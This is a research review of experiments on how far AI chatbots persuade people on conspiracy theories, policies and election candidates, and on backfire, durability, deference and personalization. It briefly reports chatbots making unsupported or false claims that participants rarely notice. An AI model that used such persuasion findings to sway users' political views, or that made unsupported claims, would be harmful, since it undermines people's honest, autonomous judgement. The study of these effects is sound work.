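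Another experiment, run in November 2025 with 6,157 people and the newest models, brought the number of models tested across both experiments to seven. This time, the chatbot always argued against the view the participant had just given. The average effect ranged from 11.8 percentage points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model persuaded people on average, whether it argued for or against a policy.

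The experiment in which everyone started out opposed had a main outcome poorly suited to detecting backfire, the share of people who supported the chatbot's position. Someone who moves from "disagree" to "strongly disagree" doesn't change that share. The five-point results from 2025 don't have this problem, so they are better evidence on backfire, even though the models were older.

### Presidential candidates

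Voters usually already have opinions about presidential candidates, and especially strong ones about Donald Trump. About two months before the 2024 election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to talk with an AI that promoted either Trump or Kamala Harris, and measured preference between the two on a 100-point scale. In conversations about policy, the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, an article from Cornell University (Waldron, 2026).

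The effects were larger in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where the experiments had 1,530 and 2,118 participants. In both countries, preferences differed by about 10 points between people whose AI argued for one candidate and people whose AI argued for the other. Forbidding the AI to use facts cut this difference by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 points in Poland.

The candidate experiments had no neutral control group, so these 10-point differences don't show how far each AI moved people. If both AIs were equally persuasive, each moved people about 5 points towards its candidate. But the difference would also be 10 points if one AI moved people 12 points towards its candidate and the other moved them 2 points away from its own.

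The answers about voting make that unlikely in Canada. The share of people who said they would vote for Mark Carney rose by 5.0 percentage points after they talked to the AI that promoted him. The standard version of the AI that promoted his opponent, Pierre Poilievre, raised Poilievre's share by 7.2 points. Neither change differed significantly between the two candidates' supporters. In the United States, the corresponding increases were 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump.

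Those answers also help address an objection in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the manuscript's title at the time. A referee asked whether anyone had switched, since someone who moves from 100 to 98 on a preference scale has barely changed their view. Some people did change how they said they would vote, though these are only intentions they stated in a survey minutes after the conversation.

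A smaller experiment by the same team provides a better test of backfire. Before a 2024 vote in Massachusetts on legalizing psychedelic drugs, the team recruited about 500 people, included a control group, and planned separate analyses for people with strong opinions. Among 99 strong opponents, an AI arguing for legalization raised support by 14.8 points relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 23.7). Among 209 strong supporters, an AI arguing against it lowered support by 5.6 points (interval 2.3 to 8.9).

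Some party supporters see their political views as part of who they are, but people with strong opinions about psychedelics may not see those opinions that way. The small effects in the American experiments suggest that attachment to a party or candidate makes persuasion harder, but not that it moves people's views in the opposite direction. However, the experiments differed in more than how well known the candidates were.

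### Moving both sides towards the middle

An AI that persuades each party's voters to like their own candidate more could widen the divide between parties without any backfire. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tried to reduce polarization instead. In December 2024, 811 Americans rated their view of US support for Ukraine on a scale from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). The midpoint, 4, meant keeping support at its current level, and Walter excluded people who chose it. GPT-4o then tried to move each person in the treated group towards 4, using arguments suited to their side. The control group discussed Ukraine with a chatbot instructed to validate their opinions without changing them.

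The persuasive chatbot reduced people's average distance from the midpoint by 0.39 scale points relative to the control group. The gap between liberals and conservatives shrank by 15%, from 1.86 points to 1.58, and did not change in the control group. The control group's chatbot validated people's opinions, which might have pushed the two sides apart and exaggerated the persuasive chatbot's relative effect.

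Walter also counted the people who moved away from the midpoint and found no significant difference between the groups, though with about 800 people in total, the experiment could have missed a small increase. The other policy and candidate experiments did not report this comparison, which is needed to tell backfire from noise.

The second trial, on whether to reduce immigration, is less informative. It compared the chatbot with a written list of arguments and with human persuaders, who earned a dollar if they changed their partner's opinion. People's distance from the midpoint fell significantly after they talked with the chatbot or read the list, but not after they talked with a human. The three treatments did not differ significantly.

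The trial had no untreated group, and Walter had again excluded everyone who began at the midpoint. Some of the remaining participants would probably have moved towards the midpoint anyway on a second rating, through regression to the mean. The trial therefore can't show whether the chatbot narrowed disagreement about immigration, or by how much.

### Expert human persuaders

An AI might lose its advantage over skilled humans when it talks to people who disagree, because a skilled human might notice their irritation and change approach. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several frontier models with laypeople, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win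 cash prizes. Participants were not told whether their partner was human.

The AI moved attitudes 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. Some debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. Their disadvantage disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI's messages to about human length and speed. With these limits, the AI made around 12 factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 without them.

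The AI's advantage was greatest with people who disagreed. Among those who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of humans. Some people would cross the midpoint through noise alone, but noise affects the results for both the AI and the humans, so it can't easily explain a difference that large. The AI also beat the humans on all ten policy issues. These results make a general backfire among opponents very unlikely, but it could still have happened in a small minority, because Hackenburg and colleagues compared average effects and did not test whether some individuals moved away from the position.

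### How quickly the effects fade

Changes in political attitudes seem to fade faster than changes in conspiracy beliefs. In the 2024 conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, the reduction in belief had not detectably shrunk after two months. In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the American election experiment, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month, according to a referee's summary in the peer review file.

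The first experiment in the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, on tuition for illegal immigrants, had a somewhat better result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved attitudes by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and 0.206 points, or 57% of the effect, remained five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the policy had almost the same effect at both times, so the conversation's effect was no more durable than the video's, at least on that issue.

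The study of expert persuaders had the longest follow-up. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 people rated their attitudes again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Walter's effect on views of Ukraine also remained statistically significant after a month, in a survey designed to look unrelated to the study.

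These follow-ups also test for a delayed backlash, in which people accept an argument at first and later turn against it. On average, people drifted back towards their old attitudes but did not end up further from the persuader's position than the control group.

### What people do afterwards

A person who moves five points on a survey scale may not act any differently. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked British participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required entering a name and email address on a separate website. Persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with non-political conversations.

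The researchers then asked whether the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Neither correlation was statistically significant. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but produced the fewest extra signatures.

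However, there are too few points to rule out a real relationship. A rough 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the second is even less certain. The correlations also compare versions of the AI, so they don't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while behaviour changed mostly among people who had. The signatures are therefore limited evidence about backlash, because the people most likely to resent the argument contributed little to that result. Participants in the first experiment could also take a donation away from the organization behind the petition and give it to another charity. On average they did not punish the organization, since the persuasive conversation made them 11.3 percentage points less likely to redirect the donation.

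In an election, backlash could lead people annoyed by a candidate's AI to turn out and vote against that candidate. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, the pro-Trump AI changed Harris supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 0.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Harris AI changed Trump supporters' by 0.2. Neither change was statistically significant. But at least half of each candidate's supporters had put their likelihood at 100 before the conversation, so they could not have reported an increase.

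The expert-persuader study also measured a more costly action, donating money. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

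### Signs of irritation

None of these studies reports the usual measure of reactance (anger plus negative thoughts), so they offer only indirect evidence about whether people resented being persuaded, and some of it suggests that they did. Walter's participants enjoyed the persuasive chatbot less than the validating one, trusted it less, and found it less attentive to their concerns, but they still moved towards its position. Reactance and persuasion can occur in the same conversation, so a positive average effect on attitudes doesn't show that people were content.

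People viewed the AI more favourably than human persuaders. In the donation experiment, they rated it as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. In the first two expert-persuader experiments, fewer people dropped out after being matched with an AI than with a human, though this may be because they tired of waiting for human replies. People also seem to have been poor at noticing false claims, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was barely correlated with how strongly people felt that their partner had "lied or made things up".

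In their 2026 study, Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. The more a chatbot challenged or rebutted what a participant said, the less that person tended to move towards its position. People may have disliked being contradicted, as reactance theory predicts. Or the chatbot may have rebutted more when a participant was already resisting. Only an experiment that randomly varies the amount of rebuttal could tell these explanations apart.

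## Why do people put up so little resistance?

Some people in these experiments seem to have resented the AI, but on average they still moved towards its position. One explanation is the content of the conversation. Believers may rarely have seen good evidence against their view, since even a well-read human debunker knows only a small part of the evidence on the many theories people might raise. If the content explains the shift, a model that argues without evidence should persuade few people, and changing how it presents itself should make little difference.

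Another explanation is that people defer to the AI. They may assume that a machine takes no political side and has no reason to mislead them, and in the 2024 experiments on conspiracy theories the researchers told participants that the AI was neutral. If this explanation is right, the AI should persuade people less when they learn that it is trying to change their minds, and it should hardly persuade people who distrust AI.

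The interaction itself might also lower people's defences. A chatbot's tone is patient and not scornful, and people can raise objections. If this is why chatbots persuade, they should persuade less when the conversation becomes a contest, when the friendly remarks are removed, or when people receive a single message they can't reply to.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested these predictions in *Just the facts*, posted in November 2026. It reports two experiments with a total of 2,193 American adults and follows the 2024 procedure. In the first, 1,290 believers had one of eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4. The baseline was close to the original, and each of the other versions changed one feature of the baseline. The second used a later model, GPT-5.2, with 903 believers and compared the baseline with a single message and with a control conversation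 on the same unrelated topics as in 2024.

The last column of the table compares each version with the baseline in the same experiment, after adjusting for how strongly people believed at the start. A negative number means belief fell less than in the baseline. The brackets contain 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% chance of including the true difference if the statistical model is right.

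| Version | Experiment | People | Fall in belief (points) | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 333 | 10.9 | – |
| Inform only | 1 | 127 | 11.6 | 0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| No facts | 1 | 129 | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |
| Concise | 1 | 137 | 13.8 | 2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| Overt aim | 1 | 132 | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
| Debate | 1 | 131 | 11.9 | 0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
| Rated statement without the person's evidence | 1 | 164 | 13.3 | 2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |
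| Rating before giving evidence | 1 | 137 | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |
| Baseline | 2 | 336 | 14.6 | – |
| Single message | 2 | 364 | 11.8 | −2.8 (−5.7 to 0.1) |
| Control | 2 | 203 | 1.4 | −13.1 (−16.5 to −9.7) |

The first experiment had no control group, so its figures include some regression to the mean. The control group in the second experiment fell by only 1.4 points, which suggests this distortion is small. It shouldn't affect comparisons between versions, because the researchers randomly assigned people to versions.

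The intervals are wide, however. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the baseline effect. It would probably have missed a change that weakened persuasion by a quarter.

### Persuasion without evidence

Only the no-facts version clearly did worse than the baseline. Costello, Pennycook and Rand instructed GPT-4 to express disbelief in the theory but to avoid evidence, alternative explanations and reasoned argument. It used stories and analogies instead, comparing conspiracy theories to a game of telephone or a magic trick. In 91% of conversations, its opening message included a request to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. Belief fell by 3.8 points, about a third as much as in the baseline, and regression to the mean probably explains some of that drop. An earlier version of *Just the facts*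 described the result as a null effect in its abstract.

This strongly supports the content explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of facts, because the instruction also removed reasoning and seems to have made the model sound evasive. When asked afterwards about the AI's comments, 24% of the no-facts group complained that it had strayed off topic or engaged only superficially, compared with 4% of the other groups. A person telling a well-chosen story might do better than a model told not to reason.

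In the concise version, GPT-4 wrote about half as many words as in the baseline and made about a third fewer claims, but belief fell at least as far. Across both experiments, the number of specific factual claims in a conversation, such as the temperature that steel in the Twin Towers reached, was unrelated to how far belief fell. Belief fell further when more of the claims were logical inferences, such as the argument that faking the moon landings would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for over 50 years. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of such inferences was associated with an extra fall of 1.5 points. Moral and political claims were associated with smaller falls. These are correlations, and the model may have argued differently with people who were harder to persuade.

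If people respond to the quality of the evidence, they should also give up false theories more readily than partly true ones. A language model with web search judged about 70% of the theories to be false or mostly false. In the first experiment, the baseline conversation lowered belief in these theories by 13.4 points, compared with 11.0 points for all theories. But in the no-facts group, belief fell slightly less for false theories than for all theories.

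The results by topic fit this less well. Average belief fell most for the theories that the moon landings were a hoax (20.6 points) and that 9/11 was an inside job (17.5). It rose for two of the 18 topics, by 0.6 points among 17 people who named MK Ultra and by 5.6 among 14 who thought COVID vaccines cause widespread harm. The second rise is weak evidence of a backfire effect, because the group is tiny and the figure involves no comparison with a control group. The second experiment did have a control group, and its treatment effect didn't differ significantly by topic.

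### Was the change an artefact of the rating?

Researchers used two versions of the conversation to test whether their measure of belief exaggerates the change. The statement that people rate usually includes some of the evidence they gave. Someone could therefore concede that a photograph proves nothing, lower her rating, and go on believing the theory. When the researchers left such evidence out of the statement, belief still fell by 13.3 points, so people were not just conceding details.

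In the other check, people rated their theory before setting out their evidence for it, rather than after. Belief fell by 10.3 points, much as in the baseline. The starting ratings also help test the suggestion by Meyer and colleagues that reflection alone lowers belief. If writing out the evidence for a belief weakens it, people who rated it beforehand should have started higher than those who rated it afterwards. They did start 2.0 points higher, but the confidence interval runs from 1.0 point lower to 5.0 points higher. Writing out the evidence might have a small effect, but not one big enough to explain the fall after the conversation.

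### A less friendly conversation

In the inform-only version, GPT-4 was instructed to describe the evidence accurately, with no mention of persuasion. It wrote about as much factual rebuttal as in the baseline but made far fewer attempts to build rapport. The concise version also made fewer such attempts. Neither version was detectably less persuasive than the baseline. Across conversations, factual rebuttal and citing credible sources predicted larger falls in belief, but rapport, stories and appeals to empathy didn't.

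Research on political attitudes has mostly produced similar results. In the *Levers* experiments, one instruction told the model to use deep canvassing, a technique built on respectful, non-judgmental listening. It did significantly worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive, according to a passage quoted in Temple Law School's *Bots Facts and Persuasion* (2025). When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert humans, the human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. But Chen and colleagues say their 2026 results contrast with the finding that information-heavy instructions increase persuasion, so the role of facts is less settled for policies than for conspiracy theories.

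A single message tailored to the person's reasons kept an estimated 79% of the baseline effect (interval 58% to 101%), so most of the persuasion doesn't depend on conversation. The missing fifth, if it is real, may be due to the message containing fewer claims (an average of 19, compared with 44 in the full conversation) rather than to the lack of dialogue.

About 5% of people assigned to the conversation did not give a final rating, compared with under 1% of those who got the message. Counting everyone who dropped out as unchanged reduced the conversation's effect only slightly, to 12.5 points relative to the control group.

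In the debate version, the researchers told people that they would be debating the AI and that each side would try to persuade the other. Belief still fell by 11.9 points. Judging by the interval, the debate label weakened the effect by at most about 3.6 points, or a third of the baseline fall. Dropout in the first experiment didn't differ significantly between versions, so there is no sign that the label drove people away.

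However, only the label changed. GPT-4 had the same instructions as in the baseline, so it had no reason to be more combative. The believer also had to defend the theory alone, against about 28 claims from the AI per conversation. This setup can't show what would have happened if a second AI had argued for the theory, supplied evidence the believer didn't have, and pointed out weaknesses in the first AI's case.

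### Deference to a machine

The overt version added a warning that the AI would try to persuade people that their belief was untrue. Belief fell by 9.1 points, slightly less than in the baseline, and the difference could easily be chance. This may be only weak evidence against the source explanation. An announced persuader should seem less impartial, but the same instructions still reminded people, within a few lines of the warning, that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental", so the warning may not have made the AI seem much less neutral.

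Trust in AI did make a difference. Costello, Pennycook and Rand combined their second experiment with the two from 2024 (2,594 people in total) and found that the treatment effect was 2.1 points larger for each step up a seven-point scale of trust. If that slope holds along the whole scale, the effect was about 13 points larger for the most trusting people than for the least trusting, a gap about as large as the average effect.

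The researchers place more emphasis on how much the less trusting people moved. People one standard deviation below average in trust still lowered their belief by about 10.7 points more than the control group did, so trust seems to help but not to be necessary. Trust was not randomly assigned, so it may also reflect something else, such as a general openness to expert opinion. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that belief also falls whether or not people recognise the AI as an AI, which would be odd if deference to machines were the main cause.

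### What participants said

After the first experiment, people whose rating had fallen wrote a sentence or two about what they had found persuasive, and everyone else explained why they had not been persuaded. GPT-4o sorted the answers by theme. The comparison excludes the no-facts group.

The 584 people whose belief fell mostly credited facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own claims. Far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. About 5% brought up the argument that a large conspiracy would be impossible to hide. Some liked that the AI was patient and polite, or that it acknowledged their concerns while refuting them.

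The 474 people who did not move down gave more varied reasons. Many complained about the content, such as a lack of depth, missing sources, repetition, or a failure to engage with their points. Others accused the AI of bias towards the official story, or said they would not trust any AI. Some found it cold, and one compared the conversation to "reading words from a textbook". A few said they already agreed with the AI, although it had argued against them.

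These answers support the content explanation, but the wording of the question probably contributed to that. People were asked what they found persuasive about "the AI's comments", which directs attention to what the AI wrote and away from their own behaviour. Someone who gave way because arguing with a machine seemed pointless would have had little reason to mention it.

### Why argue with a machine?

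Geoff Tomaino, a marketing researcher at the University of Florida, and his co-author Jung studied that possibility in research published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes the experiments. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some of them that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. In both cases a language model wrote the replies and argued against the person's initial view, so only the label differed.

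People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. They openly disagreed less often, used fewer negations and fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

Tomaino and Jung propose that people resist less because they think an AI can't change its mind. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than humans, and many said this was because it has no real opinions or its position is hard-coded. Changing someone's mind is satisfying, so people put effort into arguing with a person who might be won over and see less point in arguing with a program. Counterarguing can strengthen a person's original view, as Nyhan and Reifler had suggested, and if Tomaino and Jung are right, people do less of it with an AI.

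Three further tests support this. People argued more, and the AI label gave less of an advantage, when the researchers told them that the AI could be persuaded or when they gave them the goal of persuading their partner. Tomaino reports that the AI label lost its advantage over the human one when people read a message they couldn't answer.

Tomaino's account gives the direction of these effects but no sample sizes or effect sizes, so we can't tell how much of an AI's persuasiveness comes from people not arguing back. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), by contrast, participants who mistook an AI adviser for a human were, if anything, more likely to be persuaded by it. But 94% of those who talked with the AI identified it correctly, so the comparison depends on the few who didn't, and participants decided for themselves what they were talking to.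 Tomaino and Jung assigned the labels at random, so their evidence is better on this point.

### Do the two accounts fit together?

Good evidence and reduced counterarguing are mostly compatible explanations. Good evidence explains why people who listen to an argument change their minds, and reduced counterarguing explains why they resist it so little as they listen.

The single message and the no-facts conversations in *Just the facts* both fit either account. Participants couldn't reply to the single message, so their willingness to argue aloud with an AI couldn't affect the result, but the message still lowered belief by about 10 points relative to the control group. That much of the effect seems to need only evidence, although people may have objected silently. In the no-facts conversations, participants knew that they were talking to an AI, which should have discouraged them from arguing,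 but their beliefs fell by only 3.8 points, so a lack of opposition had little effect without facts.

The debate version is harder to reconcile with Tomaino's account. People were told that each side would try to persuade the other, which gave them the goal of persuading. In Tomaino and Jung's experiments, that goal made people more argumentative and reduced the AI's advantage. The debate instructions should therefore have weakened persuasion, but they didn't detectably do so.

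The topics may explain the difference. Anyone can think of another reason to exercise in the morning, but few people who doubt the official account of 9/11 can answer a detailed point about structural steel. Arguing back may protect an opinion better than a factual belief for which the person soon runs out of evidence. The debate label also may not have made people argue more, because they still thought the AI's position was fixed. Costello, Pennycook and Rand didn't report how much participants counterargued, though someone could count this from their transcripts. Or the debate label may have had an effect of two or three points, too small for the experiment to detect.

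Tomaino and Jung also measured a narrower effect than most persuasion experiments do. They compared an AI label with a human label while keeping the arguments the same. The label could make a real difference in that comparison and still account for only a small part of the 13-point difference between a debunking conversation and a chat about pets.

### What people might let through

If people yield because the evidence is good, they should resist more when it is poor. But if they yield partly because a machine doesn't seem worth arguing with, they may also leave false claims and faulty inferences unchallenged. Counterarguing can entrench a mistaken belief, but it is also one way people catch mistakes, so a lack of backlash is not always good.

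The weak effect of the no-facts conversations suggests that people do not accept just anything an AI writes. But those conversations visibly lacked evidence, and invented evidence is much harder to detect. Models can promote conspiracy theories as well as debunk them, and people in the expert-persuader study were poor at noticing false claims.

People do notice bad advice to some extent, however. In the experiments on AI assistants that are sometimes wrong, participants with a helpful AI adviser rated it as more reliable, less mistaken and less deceptive than participants with the other AI advisers rated theirs. A researcher interviewed for Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* suggested that knowing a chatbot makes mistakes might offer some protection. That knowledge would help only if it led people to question what the chatbot wrote, and Tomaino and Jung's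 participants did less of that when they thought they were talking to an AI.

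## Does fitting the argument to the person help, or provoke resistance?

In most of these experiments, the AI had information about the person before it started arguing. The debunking chatbots had people's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory, and some political chatbots also had people's age or party. Researchers call using either kind of information personalization. It could help by wasting less time on points the person doesn't care about, but it could also backfire if the person resents a machine that seems to have studied them.

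Studies of personalization appear to conflict partly because they mix two practices. Tailoring means answering the reasons a person has given for a view, while microtargeting means adapting a message to the person's demographic or psychological profile. Suppose a city plans to charge drivers for entering its centre. Maria, a 34-year-old mother, opposes the charge because she thinks it will drive customers away from small shops. A tailored argument would use figures on shop takings in cities that already have such a charge. A microtargeted argument might instead be that less traffic means cleaner air for young children. Maria has never mentioned air quality, so this argument relies on a guess about what matters to mothers of her age.

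### Arguments based on a profile

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate either GPT-4 or another participant on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use this information "astutely". Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, and took about ten minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

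People who debated GPT-4 when it had their profile had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human without it (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). But those groups differed in both the kind of opponent and what the opponent knew, so measuring the effect of the profile requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The 2025 article reported that this difference was significant, with a p-value of 0.04, but the calculation contained an error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the odds were 48.7% higher with the profile, with an interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher and a p-value of 0.07. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the profile helped.

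The estimate is still fairly large. If half of the people who debated GPT-4 without a profile ended up above some point on the agreement scale, 48.7% higher odds would mean that about 60% of those who debated it with a profile did. The interval for that 60% runs from 49% to 69%, which is wide because GPT-4 debated only 150 people with a profile and 150 without. Human debaters did not detectably benefit from having a profile, although they had only a few minutes to use it.

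Salvi and colleagues also report that, in every condition except the one in which GPT-4 had a profile, people tended to move towards the side they had argued for. They call this a "backfire reaction", but it isn't a backfire effect in the sense used here, because the study had no control group that skipped the debate. The researchers also assigned sides at random, so many people defended a position they didn't hold. Someone who dislikes school uniforms, defends them for ten minutes and ends up liking them more may have persuaded herself, but she hasn't become more entrenched in her original view. If the pattern bears on microtargeting at all, it counts against the idea that a profile provokes resistance, since it didn't appear when GPT-4 had one.

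In May 2024, Argyle and colleagues tested the effect of giving GPT-4 a personal profile in two experiments with more people and no debate. GPT-4 tried to move people away from their existing views on immigration (1,862 people) or on how schools should handle controversial political topics (1,819 people). Some people read a generic message, and others read one that GPT-4 had written after receiving details such as their religion, income, occupation, home city and party. Most of the persuasive treatments moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points relative to a control group that read or chatted about board games. The microtargeted message was not significantly more persuasive than the generic one, either overall or among people who started with liberal, conservative or neutral views.

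Between 307 and 318 people read each version in each experiment, about twice as many as debated each version of GPT-4 in Salvi and colleagues' study. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

Two more groups had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4, which again had their profile. In one group it argued directly, with about the same effect as a single message. In the other it used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws out a person's own reasons to change. This is a kind of tailoring, since it works with whatever the person brings up, but GPT-4 had instructions not to introduce new arguments. Motivational interviewing was often the least effective of the four approaches, and it had no significant effect on immigration attitudes. Like the no-facts version in *Just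 the facts*, this result suggests that attention to the person does not make up for missing evidence.

The *Levers* experiments, with almost 77,000 people, were large enough to detect a much smaller benefit. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalizing added more than one point. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so the gain was about 5% of that. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence added about five times as much as personalization did.

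The first of these experiments used tailoring, giving the model the person's rating and their written explanation of it. The other two added microtargeting, using nine more details about the person, including age, party and trust in AI, to train the models or select their replies. The gains were similar across methods, so the extra details don't seem to have added much, although the methods also differed in other ways.

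The 0.43 points probably understate the value of tailoring. A model that knew nothing in advance still talked with the person for about seven turns and could answer any reasons that came up. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of knowing those reasons beforehand. It doesn't show what would happen if the model ignored them.

The three results on personalization are all compatible with a true gain of about half a point. Such a gain would show up in *Levers*, be too small for Argyle and colleagues to detect, and fall within the corrected interval from Salvi and colleagues. Argyle and colleagues cited an early version of the debate study as evidence that customization brings significant benefits, but the correction weakens that evidence.

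A profile might still matter more in short exchanges than in long ones. In the debates, GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage. Its writing style was much the same with and without a profile, and Salvi and colleagues suspect that the profile influenced which issues it raised. Choosing the right issue could matter a lot when there is room for only one or two. In a long conversation the model can raise many issues, so it would probably matter less if the person didn't care about some of them.

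### Arguments that answer a person's reasons

A cleaner test of tailoring would keep the issue and the type of argument the same, and change only whether the argument addresses the person's own reason. *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) reports two such experiments. People described a deeply held attitude and a "focal belief" central to it. For some of them, a language model then wrote a factual argument against that belief. For others, it argued against a "distal belief", one relevant to the attitude that they hadn't mentioned. A third group got a placebo. Maria's focal belief is that the charge hurts small shops, and a distal belief might be that it doesn't reduce traffic.

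Both kinds of argument weakened the belief they addressed, and the effects lasted at least a week. But arguments against the focal belief changed people's attitudes more, and those changes lasted better. This may explain why fact-checks often correct a belief but barely change the attitude, which may not depend on that belief.

A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose that a change in one belief changes an attitude in proportion to a weight *w*, which represents how much the attitude depends on that belief:

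change in attitude = *w* × change in belief.

Suppose *w* is 0.4 for Maria's belief about shops and 0.1 for her belief about traffic. If a good argument lowers her belief about shops by 20 points, her opposition to the charge falls by 8 points. An equally convincing argument about traffic lowers her opposition by only 2 points, because she cares less about traffic.

Factual arguments against a belief that supports a deeply held attitude were also less likely, on average, to backfire than arguments against a side issue, even though people have the most reason to defend such a belief. This may not hold for hostile tailored arguments. Tailoring doesn't require a conversation either. In *Just the facts*, a single message written to answer a person's reasons had most of the effect of a full dialogue.

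### Adding a person's values

*Dialogues on Democracy* found no significant difference in effect between dialogues that answered people's reasons and dialogues that also appealed to their values. Its two experiments took place before the 2024 election, with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. In the information-tailored dialogue, GPT-4 Turbo received the person's claim, how strongly they believed it and their explanation. In the values-tailored dialogue, it also received a summary of what the person had written about their values and was instructed to fit its arguments to those values.

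The effects were small. In *Supplementary Materials for Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues report that in the first experiment, the information-tailored dialogue lowered people's certainty about their own claim by 4.1 points out of 100, compared with an AI that called the claim false and gave no evidence. In the second experiment, it lowered certainty by 4.4 points compared with a chat about cats and dogs. The values-tailored dialogue, tested only in the first experiment, lowered certainty by 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but it did significantly reduce the belief that fraud had changed the election result. The two dialogues were statistically indistinguishable, but the evidence that the values-tailored one worked is weaker, and there is no sign that knowing people's values helped.

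In the second experiment, certainty was 0.2 points higher among people who talked to the AI that only contradicted them than among people who chatted about pets, with a standard error of 1.1. Flat contradiction didn't noticeably weaken people's belief in their own claims, but it didn't cause noticeable backlash either. Tailored arguments don't seem to have made committed believers more certain, since certainty fell most among the strongest deniers, although people who start near 100 also have more room to drop.

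*Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, a University of Maryland study, had less encouraging results on the same topic. Most people finished with views indistinguishable from those they started with, even though ChatGPT's rebuttals were personalized and civil. ChatGPT also drifted from its instructions and made unsupported claims during the study.

The results are less contradictory than they sound. If one person in five dropped by 20 points and nobody else moved, the average would drop by 4 points even though most people's views had not changed.

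### When the chatbot does the adapting

An AI that knows a person's views can use them to find better arguments, but it can also start to agree with the person. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) looked for both effects in an experiment with 266 people and 50 topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. One group read a fixed statement opposing their view. The other two groups debated GPT-4o for at least ten minutes, with the chatbot initially taking the opposite side. For one of these groups, the chatbot also had each person's written argument on the topic and a long profile covering their demographics, personality, attitudes to AI and opinions on related subjects. This personalization again combines microtargeting and tailoring.

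People's ratings changed by an average of 0.75 points on a five-point scale after the fixed statement, 0.87 after the standard chatbot and 0.93 after the personalized one. Neither chatbot's result was statistically significantly different from the fixed statement's. With only 82 to 84 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

Those averages can't show whether anything backfired, because Jiang and colleagues measured the size of each change and ignored its direction. If half of a group moved one point towards the chatbot's position and half moved one point away, the group would score the same as one in which everybody moved one point towards it. Noise in the ratings also counts as change, which is probably one reason the fixed statement scored as high as 0.75.

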